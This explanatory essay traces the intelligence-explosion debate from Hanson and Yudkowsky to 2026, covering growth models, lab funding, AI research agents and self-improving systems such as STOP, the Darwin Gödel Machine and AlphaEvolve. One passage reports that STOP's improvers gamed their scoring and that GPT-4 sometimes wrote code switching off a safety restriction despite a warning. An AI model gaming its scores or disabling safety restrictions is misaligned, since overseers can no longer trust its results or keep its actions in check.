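Shulman used Hanson's own scenario against him. A billion-dollar project to copy brains might employ thousands of researchers. Once it could run a copied researcher for less than a human wage, it would stop hiring people and run more copies. He described the result with three quantities: *s*, the research done so far, *h*, the hardware available, and *e*, the number of copied researchers that each unit of hardware can run. Research then accumulates at the rate

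ds/dt = h × e(s)

where *e* rises as the researchers learn to make the copies more efficient. For example, a discovery that makes the copies 1% more efficient adds 10 researchers to a project with enough hardware for 1,000. A project with enough hardware for 10 million gets another 100,000 from the same discovery. With enough hardware, Shulman argued, the improvements would feed on one another and set off an intelligence explosion.

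Hanson called this a basic economic confusion. A valuable product makes a company rich, but it doesn't necessarily make the company better at finding the next one, and other rich companies can invest in research too. A company that uses its own copies also gives up the money it could earn by renting them out. Shulman answered that these copies were researchers, who do help a company find the next product. Miller pointed out that a lagging firm could borrow as much as it needed if investors expected it to profit eventually. Shulman thought this worked only as long as lenders trusted the law to protect their money and governments didn't step in. He very much doubted that an American or Chinese president who understood what was happening would leave the technology in private hands.

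Miller thought the first such machine might be absurdly expensive to run. A group with $300 million could rent spare computing time instead of buying computers, and so use perhaps $3 billion worth of hardware for a thousand hours. The machine might need ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one. But once everyone saw that it worked and that prices were falling, governments would spend trillions. He feared that the American and Chinese militaries would each take huge risks with safety to avoid losing the race.

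Both guests described takeoffs that involved more than a handful of people in a basement. In Shulman's scenario, the leader needs a national supply of computers, or billionaires and chief executives willing to provide them. Miller's scenario has a private pioneer setting off a race between states. Yudkowsky commented on the effect of speed: "Any sufficiently slow FOOM is indistinguishable from an investment opportunity." Hanson agreed, and said this was why he needed positive reasons to believe that any particular takeoff would be fast.

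### The return on cognitive reinvestment

By 2013 Yudkowsky thought the argument needed more economics. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he said the key question was the return on "cognitive reinvestment". A mind can use its thinking to get a larger brain, a faster brain or a better design, each of which lets it do more thinking. The return is how much extra thinking it gets for the thinking it puts in. He described three possibilities for this return.

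In an "intelligence fizzle", each step takes far more work than the last. Suppose the return is the base-10 logarithm of the work invested. A million units of work then produce 6 units of improvement. If the AI adds those 6 to the original million and tries again, it gets about 6.000003 units, so such an AI might not be worth building.

In an "intelligence combustion", AIs join the world economy and growth speeds up gradually. No single AI can contribute more than a tiny fraction of all progress in computer science. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, but noted that Hanson hadn't confirmed it.

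In an "intelligence explosion", the first AI to get a lasting return on its improvements quickly becomes far more capable by rewriting its software or by buying or stealing more hardware. Yudkowsky explained the physics of Fermi's reactor in more detail to show why speed matters. Its reaction doubled only every two minutes because it depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that are released after a delay. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to sustain the reaction, with the same multiplication factor of 1.0006, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI that can improve its code in an afternoon would advance much faster than one that has to wait for new chip factories, even if each improvement brings the same return.

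### A simple growth model

A simple equation, which isn't taken from Yudkowsky's paper, makes it easier to compare these cases:

dI/dt = cI^k

*I* is a system's ability to do research, *c* sets the overall pace, and the exponent *k* measures how strongly its present ability speeds up further improvement. (Yudkowsky used the letter *k* for the multiplication factor, which is a different quantity.) Under this equation, each doubling of ability takes 2^(1−k) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, then:

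| k | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as long | about 2,470 years |
| 0.9 | 1.07 times as long | about 42 years |
| 1 | equally long | 20 years |
| 1.1 | 0.93 times as long | about 11 years |
| 2 | half as long | just under 2 years |

When *k* is below 1, progress continues but each doubling takes longer. When *k* equals 1, growth is exponential, like compound interest. When *k* is above 1, the equation reaches infinity in a finite time, which is two years if *k* is 2 and about fifteen years if *k* is 1.1. A real system can't become infinite, so it would first run into some limit, such as hardware, energy or a shortage of good ideas.

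Yudkowsky's keyhole also looks wider in the table. Values of *k* between 0.9 and 1.1 all give a millionfold increase in 11 to 42 years, which is neither a fizzle nor a matter of hours. If a limit then stopped the growth, people would never see the difference between a *k* just below 1 and one just above it.

In an illustration with invented numbers, a small team starts with a millionth of the research capacity of the rest of the world. If everyone else stands still and *k* is 1, the team needs about 20 doublings to match them, because 2^20 is about a million. But some of its ideas will leak. If half of them do, the rest of the world gains half a doubling each time the team doubles its capacity, so the gap closes at half the speed.

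| Team's doubling time | No leaks | Half leaks | 90% leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20 years | 40 years | 200 years |
| 1 month | 20 months | 40 months | 200 months |
| 1 day | 20 days | 40 days | 200 days |

If everything leaks at once, the team never catches up, but leaks usually take time. Suppose other people copy everything a year late. A team that doubles its capacity every month doubles 12 times before the copying starts, which multiplies its capacity by 4,096. It then still has only about 0.4% of the rest of the world's capacity, and from then on everybody grows at the same rate. A team that doubles every week overtakes the rest of the world after 20 weeks, before anyone has copied anything. To overtake it within the one-year lead, a team has to double at least once every 18 days.

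Hanson saw that a great deal depended on how fast an AI could grow. He wrote that he found it hardest to believe that an AI could grow so quickly, perhaps doubling in an hour, that it would finish before other teams could react. Yudkowsky had described a race in which copied minds think 10,000 times faster than people, so that a lead of fifty minutes is worth almost a year of work.

But strong feedback does not by itself favor a small team. With a *k* of 2, a system's doubling time is inversely proportional to its ability. If the rest of the world's research acted as a single pool and followed the same equation, it would start with a million times the team's ability and double in a millionth of the time. The team can win only if its work feeds back into itself in a way that the world's research does not. The debate therefore depended largely on whether a thousand scientists are a poor substitute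 for one very good mind, and on whether other people can copy the design.

### What would have counted as evidence

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about what sort of evidence mattered, though later commentators have tried to judge who won their debate. In June 2008 Hanson tested Yudkowsky's view against history. He reasoned that if changes to the process of improvement itself have the largest effects, they should coincide with the largest jumps in growth. He listed five dramatic events in the fossil record, from the first cells to the first multicellular animals, and thought perhaps two fitted this pattern. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but he found it implausible that writing had caused farming, since few people could write and what they wrote didn't help farmers much.

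Yudkowsky said it had never occurred to him to draw such predictions from his view. He cared about how fast a process finds good designs, and he thought fossils and population figures were too far removed from that. Hanson answered that he couldn't see how anyone could have much confidence in ideas that didn't connect with any data. But his own forecast was also hard to refute, because he gave a chance of one-quarter to one-half that the historical pattern of growth would not continue.

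Hanson's and Yudkowsky's arguments imply some tests. Hanson would have had to change his mind if one project found a new design that made its AI improve far faster than rivals could copy the design. Steady progress through many small improvements, with several groups at about the same level, would have supported him. So would projects that used similar designs and quickly adopted one another's ideas, since Yudkowsky expected AI projects to have little in common.

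Yudkowsky wrote that he would be "downright indignant" if better-designed minds running a million times faster than people made slower technological progress than human engineers. His position would also have been weaker if each further step in intelligence had needed vastly more effort, even with intelligent designers in charge. In the 2013 paper, he proposed that each side write down its curves for return on investment, so that everyone could see which ones past observations had already ruled out.

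Most of this evidence would appear only after an AI had begun doing much of its own development. Until then, both men expected people to do the work, so years of gradual progress would not have settled the debate. Yudkowsky's guess that a human-level mind could run on a desktop computer was easier to check early, because researchers could measure how much compute each new ability took.

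## 2010–2026: What building such systems has taken in money, people and computing

In 2008 Yudkowsky suspected that a desktop computer could run a mind about as capable as a person. But such a mind must first be built, and for neural networks that has been the expensive part. DeepMind and OpenAI both started small, discovered this within a few years, and each turned to a very rich company for help.

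### DeepMind

Shane Legg, who had told Yudkowsky in 2008 that someone else would probably build AGI first, founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Legg later told the journalist Cade Metz that they needed an investor crazy enough to fund an AGI company. Legg and Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit in 2010 and met Peter Thiel, the Singularity Institute's most important donor. Thiel supplied £1.4 million of the first £2 million, a total about five times what the institute spent that year. Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk also invested.

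In December 2013, DeepMind's researchers described a program that learned seven Atari games using only the screen and the score. It beat earlier methods on six of them and an expert human player on three. This was close to the "AGI Sputnik" Goertzel had hoped for, a result that would persuade people with money. In January 2014, Google bought the company, which had fewer than a hundred employees, for a reported $400 million to $650 million.

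Hassabis has said he sold DeepMind to Google because he would rather work on intelligence than spend his career building a company the size of Google to pay for that work. In 2019 DeepMind lost about £477 million, and Google's parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. Engineers who left with the code, as Yudkowsky's plan of 2000 allowed, would have needed someone to cover losses of that size. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for more legal independence and failed to get it.

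### OpenAI

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its founders included Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. Its backers pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction of this in the next few years". It eventually received about $130 million in donations.

OpenAI later wrote that its founders realized in early 2017 that "building AGI will require vast quantities of compute". They argued about who should control a company that could raise the money for it, and Musk left the board in February 2018. That December he wrote to the others that several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

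In March 2019 OpenAI, with about 100 employees, created a company that could take investors' money but capped their profits. It said it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing and in attracting talented people. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and much more later. In December 2024 OpenAI wrote, "We once again need to raise more capital than we'd imagined," and said investors wanted ordinary shares. In October 2025 it became a more conventional company, in which the original nonprofit holds about a quarter of the shares.

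In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to resign and follow him to Microsoft. The board gave in within days. Yudkowsky had wanted his engineers to have this power. The threat worked at OpenAI because Microsoft had enough computers and was ready to take the staff.

### Few people with a great deal of money

Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They announced a "lean" team with one goal, a safe superintelligence, and no products to distract it. The company raised $1 billion that September, when it had ten employees, and another $2 billion by April 2025, when it had about twenty. The $3 billion total comes to about $150 million per employee and is more than fifty times what Yudkowsky's institute spent from 2010 to 2024.

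A company like this has few people but is large by other measures. Its founders evidently agreed with Yudkowsky that a small, brilliant group can supply the ideas, but they still raised billions of dollars. Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the company had more compute for research than its size suggested, because rivals use much of theirs to serve customers.

### Running a mind and making one

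Yudkowsky estimated in 2001 that a human-level mind would need at most 10^14 operations a second to run, but this did not include the computing needed to create one. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took roughly 2 × 10^25 operations. At 10^14 operations a second, that would take more than 6,000 years, even at full efficiency. People run useful language models on a single desktop computer, so his guess about running a mind has held up better than the idea that a small project could make one.

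Altman said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. A laboratory also pays for the experiments before a final training run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, most of it on research and development. Yudkowsky's 2000 plan allowed $100 million to $1 billion or more for its entire final stage. OpenAI's staff grew to about 3,000 by mid-2025.

### How much of the research AI does

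People at these laboratories now give much of their work to AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a report from November 2026, covers the coding agents that the company's researchers use, which are language models that can write and run programs by themselves for hours. In October the agents completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

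The rate depends heavily on the type of work:

| Type of work | Agents' estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

A 46% success rate still leaves people with a lot to do. If a project consists of ten such tasks in a row, and each has to succeed before the next can start, agents working alone would finish about one project in 2,400. At a 79% success rate, they would finish about one in eleven. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work the agents present as finished can contain mistakes that people have to correct, so researchers still need to check it.

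At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Over 250 working days, the median rate is $600,000 a year, twelve times what Yudkowsky's first budget allowed for each programmer. OpenAI runs its own models, so its real costs may be well below list price, but an outside group would have to pay close to list price.

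The Russian technology site iXBT gives more detail from the same report in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). By mid-October, more than two-thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once. OpenAI also asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep the agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's people or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute, which suggests that compute was harder to spare.

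People still supplied most of the main ideas behind OpenAI's latest models. Staff who worked on safety and the later stages of training credited people with all of these ideas, while some who worked on the first stage said they had developed ideas together with an agent. Up to August, researchers rarely used agents for high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). One researcher thought people were still better at judging which ideas were worth trying, but wasn't at all sure how long that would last.

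The agents' work has grown much faster than measured progress. The agents went from doing half a working day's work for each day a researcher worked to doing 5.7 days' worth, an elevenfold increase. OpenAI put recent progress at 16.4 points a year on its internal version of Epoch AI's index of model abilities. Epoch AI's estimate, which starts from late 2024, is 14 points a year. The two figures cover different periods, and much of the work behind the models was done before agent use surged, so nobody can yet tell from them what effect the agents have had. They show no sudden acceleration, but Yudkowsky didn't expect one while people still directed the work.

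In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reads OpenAI's data as evidence against forecasts of a fast takeoff. Many of these forecasts extend a trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete on standard tests. Naam finds that the length of real tasks OpenAI's agents could handle at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. This may be because real work is messier than a test with a clear right answer. But OpenAI's staff may also have given the agents harder jobs as the agents improved, which would make progress look slower than it was.

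In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the field had reached the stage of "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy". Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* quotes this and his statement that it was not yet self-improving AI. A year later, AI agents are doing larger parts of the work of improving the next AI.

### Self-improving programs by a handful of people

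Small groups have meanwhile built programs that rewrite parts of themselves, and some of these programs work. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the first to use a language model. The system starts with a short program, the seed improver, which gives the model a piece of code and a description of how the code will be scored. The model suggests several new versions, and the improver returns the one with the highest score.

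The four researchers then gave the improver its own code to improve. They scored each new improver by how well it improved programs for another task, such as finding a hidden pattern in strings of ones and zeros when some of the examples are wrong. The highest-scoring one became the improver for the next round.

With GPT-4 as the model, the average score rose over the first few rounds. The researchers then tried an improver from the fourth round on five other problems. On one, finding values that satisfy a long list of logical conditions, the seed improver scored 21.2% and the new one scored 75.1%. On another, assigning facilities to places, the score rose only from 20.6% to 22.1%. GPT-4 had proposed several search strategies, including some that researchers published only after its training data ended.

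The method did not change GPT-4 itself, and it failed with weaker models. With GPT-3.5, GPT-4's predecessor, only 12% of runs produced an improvement of at least 3%, and on average the improvers got worse. Its ideas were often reasonable, but its code was too simple or wrong. A program therefore has to be fairly good before it can improve itself this way, which is the chicken-and-egg limit Yudkowsky had described.

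The improvers also found loopholes, as Eurisko's heuristics had. One returned answers in an unexpected format that gave it an accuracy of more than 1,000%. In about 42 of 10,000 attempts to improve the seed, GPT-4 wrote code that switched off a safety restriction. The rate was no lower when the researchers added a warning against doing so.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, gave a program more of its own code to change, with tests in place of the proofs in Schmidhuber's design. Their program is a coding agent, which consists of a language model and ordinary Python code that gives it tools and instructions. The loop has these steps:

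1. The system picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far. It favors agents that score well and have few offspring, but any agent without a perfect score has some chance.
2. A separate language model reads the records of the parent's failures and proposes one improvement.
3. The parent writes this improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

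After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the problems on SWE-bench, a set of real faults from open-source software, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. The best open hand-designed system for the same model solved 51.0% of the same problems. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and had started making several attempts at a problem and having a language model choose the best one.

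One SWE-bench run took two weeks and cost about $22,000. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version in which the first agent made all the changes, so improvements never helped produce later ones, and it reached 39.0%. Its lower score is the best evidence here that the recursion itself helped, but this version cost only about $10,000, and the full system's extra spending may explain part of the difference. A version that kept only its latest working agent reached 23.0%. Many useful changes came from agents that had scored worse than their parents, and this version could not return to an earlier agent after a bad change.

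The program could have learned to pass the test without becoming a better programmer, since the model that proposed improvements could see the official tests for failed problems. The researchers checked the changes by hand and found no sign of this. The agent that had developed on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which it had never seen, so a large part of the gain came from better programming.

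The program couldn't alter its language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or the rules for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues left training a new model to future work because it takes so much computing. When they put the next version of Claude into their best agent, its SWE-bench score rose from 50.0% to 59.5%. That gain came from a better model that Anthropic had trained and the researchers could rent, not from any change the agent made to itself.

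Later projects have tried to leave fewer parts of the self-improvement loop fixed. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by looking at whole family lines of agents, since an agent that programs well may not be good at producing better agents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) cites Hyperagents, in which the procedure for making changes can itself change. This is closer to Good's learning of type II.

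### One person and one graphics processor

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, published autoresearch, a research loop that one person can run. He introduced it with a joke about a future in which the code is in its 10,205th generation and nobody can tell whether that number is right. In the published version, an agent changes the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, keeps the change if the result is better, and repeats all night (Karpathy, 2026). The training code runs on a single graphics processor.

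Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a somewhat larger model. According to Data Science Dojo, this cut the time needed to train it to the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The 11% saving is impressive because Karpathy is an expert and had already spent a lot of time tuning the code by hand.

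Some critics said that Google and others had automated this sort of search years earlier. Karpathy answered that the older methods were far weaker, because his agent could write any code, learn from earlier experiments and look things up on the internet. But the agent improves a small model that is much less capable than itself, so the next night's agent is no better at research. Karpathy expects all the leading laboratories to run such agents at full scale, where the training code is far longer than his 630 lines.

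### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind automated part of the self-improvement loop with a system called AlphaEvolve. *AlphaEvolve* (2025) names 18 developers, so this system also had a small team. The system keeps a collection of programs that solve a given problem, and Google's Gemini models write new versions of the better ones. An automatic evaluator runs and scores each version, and the best become the basis for the next round. The user typically supplies the evaluator, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025).

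AlphaEvolve found a way to divide up the large matrix multiplications in Gemini's training that made them 23% faster and cut total training time by 1%. It also wrote a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing power worldwide. On a set of more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%.

Here a model has shortened the training of its successors, which is literally recursive self-improvement, but the process is slow. If each generation of Gemini cut training time by another 1%, it would take 69 generations to halve it. People still decide what to optimize and when to train a new model, and they write the scoring rules.

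The 1% saving is worth far more to Google than to a small group. On a $100 million training run, it saves $1 million, enough to pay for 45 runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, while on one of those runs it would save $220. Shulman had made the same argument about hardware in the debate with Hanson.

| System | Named developers | Result | Cost or resources | What the loop can't change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
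| STOP | 4 | 21.2% to 75.1% on its best new problem | Repeated calls to GPT-4 | GPT-4 and the scoring |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 5 | 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench | About $22,000 and two weeks | Claude, the tests and the choice of parents |
| Autoresearch | 1 | 2.02 to 1.80 hours of training | Two days of experiments | The agent, the measure of success and the time limit |
| AlphaEvolve | 18 | 1% less training time for Gemini | Google's models and data centers | The evaluator |

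The first three systems all depend on a large model that someone else paid to train. Dario Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive, said in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If it cost $30 million, that would have paid for more than 1,300 runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Most of what Yudkowsky expected a small team to design, such as a sense for code and a store of concepts, is inside the rented model, and the small team writes the software around it.

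### Do better algorithms help small projects?

Small projects might still catch up if better algorithms made training cheap enough. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that models became about 22,000 times more efficient from 2012 to 2023. If that gain applied at every scale, a group could have replaced a $22 million training run with a $1,000 one, even if computer prices had not changed.

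In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out where the 22,000-fold gain came from. They took a small modern language model, undid its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same score. Most of the improvements made less than a twofold difference. Multiplied together, the separate gains suggested a 21.7-fold increase in efficiency over the older design used for comparison, but the measured increase was 7.9-fold. Even with other researchers' estimates for better data and a few other advances, the total gain for small models was about 76-fold. With a gain of that size, the $22 million run would still cost about $290,000.

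The researchers found most of the missing gain in two changes that help more as models get bigger. The first was the switch from an older type of network, the LSTM, to the Transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The trend gives a factor of 352 when extended to the training budgets of 2023. The second change was a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from, which adds a factor of 3.7. Multiplying these by 2.6 for everything else gives roughly 3,400, still short of 22,000.

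The largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns, so the factor of 352 depends on extending a trend a very long way. The 2024 study had looked for gains that grow with scale and found them negligible. But the measurements on small models, which matter most to a small project, don't depend on the extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that efficiency has risen by a factor of tens of thousands for builders with the most compute, while small builders have gained little more from algorithms than from better hardware. They didn't study advances after 2023, such as models that reason at length before answering.

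This also matters for an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares two simple formulas for an AI's capability, *C*, in terms of the quality of its algorithms, *A*, and its training compute, *T*. In the usual one, *C* = *A* × *T*. The other is an extreme case of algorithms that need scale:

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where min(*A*, *T*) is whichever of the two is smaller. Suppose *A* and *T* are both 10, so *C* is 100 in either formula. A seed AI then makes its algorithms 100 times better without getting any more compute. Under the usual formula, its capability rises to 10,000. Under the other, it stays at 100 until somebody buys more computers. Yudkowsky's plan for a small team needs the world to be closer to the first formula.

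The same paper offers another explanation, which is more hopeful for small groups. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because their employers kept buying larger computers. If compute had stopped growing, they might have looked harder for methods that need little of it. An automated researcher could still look for such methods, but nobody has tested this on any scale.

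A group with little compute would also have trouble recognizing some of the best ideas. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method could even make a small model worse but a large one much better. A loop like Karpathy's would discard such a method after five minutes.

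## 2018–2026: Whether a small group could still do it

As the cost of training AI rose past $100 million, longtime readers of Yudkowsky went back to check his early forecasts. In June 2022, Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, published a widely discussed review, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. Yudkowsky had recently written that humanity was almost certain to die, and Garfinkel thought too many readers were taking this on trust.

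Garfinkel thought two of the forecasts had clearly failed: that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and kill everyone, and that the Singularity Institute would build a seed AI. He also expected the scenario Yudkowsky defended against Hanson to prove wrong, in which a few programmers with a modest computer build an AI that suddenly outgrows the rest of the world. Yudkowsky had supported it with the small size of the human genome and the gap between chimpanzees and people, but Garfinkel thought this evidence was far too weak for such an extreme prediction. He pointed out that even if the program for a mind were short, computing power could still be the main obstacle to developing it.

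One of Garfinkel's examples makes Yudkowsky's view sound more extreme than the record supports. Garfinkel reported that Yudkowsky had found it plausible for economic output to grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. But a footnote shows that Hanson had supplied the number. Yudkowsky replied that it didn't sound right, except perhaps for the last stretch, after the AI had nanotechnology. He also said that reaching the critical point would take some years.

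Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked and said a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He gave about a 50% chance that he would want to correct something. Yudkowsky was about twenty when he made the nanotechnology forecast, and one critic compared quoting it to digging up somebody's high-school essay. Garfinkel replied that people don't usually found an organization and spend years on the ideas in a high-school essay.

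Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, objected that most people with cleaner records had never made big claims. In a new field, he wrote, "a mixed track record is the price of entry". Garfinkel answered that a person can be unusually original without giving unusually reliable probabilities. The selection of examples matters a great deal for judging Yudkowsky as a forecaster, but less for judging the belief that a small team could build a seed AI, because the institute had organized itself around that belief.

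### Scoring the 2008 debate

In 2023 a LessWrong member tried to avoid the selection problem by scoring a single document, the book of the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate. For each prediction that later events could test, the reviewer asked whether someone who had believed Hanson or someone who had believed Yudkowsky would have been more surprised.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
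| Was Cyc, Lenat's hand-entered store of knowledge, promising? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Would hand-coded AI or copied brains come first? | AI | Copied brains, by a little | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| Would AIs easily share what they had learned? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Would an improvement to one AI carry over to others? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Would algorithms matter far more than compute? | Yes | No | Hanson |
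| How much existing human knowledge would AI need? | Little | A great deal | Unclear |
| Would progress come from a few deep insights? | Yes | No, from many small ones | Unclear |

The reviewer concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better overall, though other weightings gave anything from a tie to a clear win for him.

The questions about sharing and compute matter most for a small team. The leading laboratories all use the Transformer design, so a better way to train Transformers is useful to everybody. This helps a small group keep up but makes it hard to get far ahead. Some commenters disputed the score on learned knowledge because companies mostly train each new model from scratch instead of copying knowledge from another model, much as Yudkowsky would have guessed.

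On compute, the reviewer pointed to AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Graphics processors let its makers train a far larger network than before in about a week. From then until 2020, the compute used in training runs doubled about every six months, a 65,000-fold increase.

One commenter defended Yudkowsky by imagining that someone had sent the Transformer paper back to 2008. The commenter argued that researchers could have gone a long way with the computers they had and would have known to build more. They would certainly have made faster progress, but the best supercomputer of 2008 did about 10^15 operations a second and would have needed more than 600 years to train GPT-4. A small team that knew the method would have known what to buy but would still have needed the money.

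The evidence on whether AI systems need human knowledge is mixed. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying human games, and Yudkowsky took this as support for his view. Hanson replied that he had always expected narrow tools to manage without much human knowledge. The most general systems since then have been language models, which depend on human writing.

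In September 2021 Yudkowsky told Jaan Tallinn that deep learning in the 2010s had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" than the picture he had defended against Hanson. He took this as a warning that reality can be more extreme than he had argued. He also told Ngo that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was simpler in design and more general than he would have expected, and that this put the truth even further from Hanson's position than Yudkowsky's own had been. The LessWrong reviewer searched the book for a clear prediction of this kind and didn't find one.

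Yudkowsky conceded that many recent results had come from spending heavily on compute, but he attributed this to the researchers' limits rather than to a basic fact about computer science. On this view, smarter researchers would have needed less compute. This may be true, but it is hard to test, and it doesn't help a small human team, which has the same limits.

### Christiano's slightly worse machine

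In the 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, explained why he didn't expect a lone project to get far ahead of the others. He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will probably build a very powerful one. Such systems would already be worth a lot of money, so large companies would be making them and competing to improve them. If their systems were ten times as good as a small group's, the group would need to find a tenfold improvement that all its richer rivals had missed in order to catch up.

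In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander summarizes the common-sense part of the argument as "slightly less cool versions of cool things are still pretty cool". The historical part is that most technologies have improved gradually. Even the Industrial Revolution looks like a smooth curve on a graph of British output.

Christiano turned this into a prediction that the world's output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, while output in recent decades has taken about 25 years to double. People call this view "slow takeoff", which is a little misleading, because Christiano expected AI to transform the world sooner than his opponents did, while AI was still fairly weak.

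Yudkowsky went through the essay line by line in September 2021 (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He agreed that there is nearly always a precursor. Fermi's reactor, for example, was almost self-sustaining an hour before it became so. But he denied that a machine with 95% of the technology has anything like 95% of the effect. Chimpanzees, he noted, have nearly all of our brain design but don't get a tenth of the way to the Moon. He also asked which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value.

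He also thought weaker AI would have trouble changing the economy, however good it was. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, he wrote, and the rest of the wait is for approval. He mainly expected world output to keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone.

Christiano replied to the chimpanzee example that evolution wasn't trying to make chimpanzees useful, whereas companies will be trying to make AI useful at every stage, so its usefulness should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance. He still took the example to show that a small change can make a mind far more general, and thought AI researchers might find such a change too. The example is a good reason to think such a change exists, but it doesn't show whether an AI company will find it before building a huge business on less general systems.

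So far, language models have attracted hundreds of millions of users and enormous investment without setting off an intelligence explosion, which fits Christiano's expectation better than Yudkowsky's. But world output is growing far more slowly than 19% a year, so Christiano's own test remains unresolved.

Yudkowsky's reply also shows how far he had moved from the idea of a small team working in a basement. His example of a sudden takeoff begins inside DeepMind, where excited researchers give a promising program ten times as much computing time. This takeoff would still be local, but it would start in one of the world's best-funded laboratories.

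### Byrnes and the brain-like method

Steven Byrnes, who studies AI safety by way of neuroscience, still expects something close to the old picture. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that a small group working on a new kind of AI will go from unimpressive results to superintelligence in somewhere between no time at all and two years. He guesses this will probably happen 5 to 25 years from now. His argument has four main premises:

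1. Language models will never become superintelligent, even with further training and better software around them. Byrnes states this as a belief and doesn't argue for it in the essay.
2. A much better learning method exists, because the brain uses one. He thinks the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is roughly one learning algorithm repeated about 100 million times. It has to be fairly simple because its design fits in the genome, and it invented farming and rockets without any redesign.
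3. The method needs very little compute. Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could train and run a human-level mind, with a thousandth of the compute that went into the language models of 2022.
4. Once the method does anything impressive, finishing the job will take at most about 30 person-years. *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast scenario, puts the equivalent work for language models at millions of person-years.

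The fourth premise depends on how the two kinds of system learn. A language model becomes useful early because it imitates human text. A brain-like system has to work things out for itself, so it will get little attention until it can do something language models can't. By then, Byrnes argues, it will have nearly all the parts it needs. Thirty person-years is fifteen people working for two years, a small team like the one Yudkowsky had planned.

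Byrnes's scenario doesn't need a seed AI. He thinks people will do the important part by finding the right method, though self-improvement might shorten the last stage. He accepts that profitable technologies rarely appear long after someone could have invented them, but offers wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as exceptions.

### The replies to Byrnes

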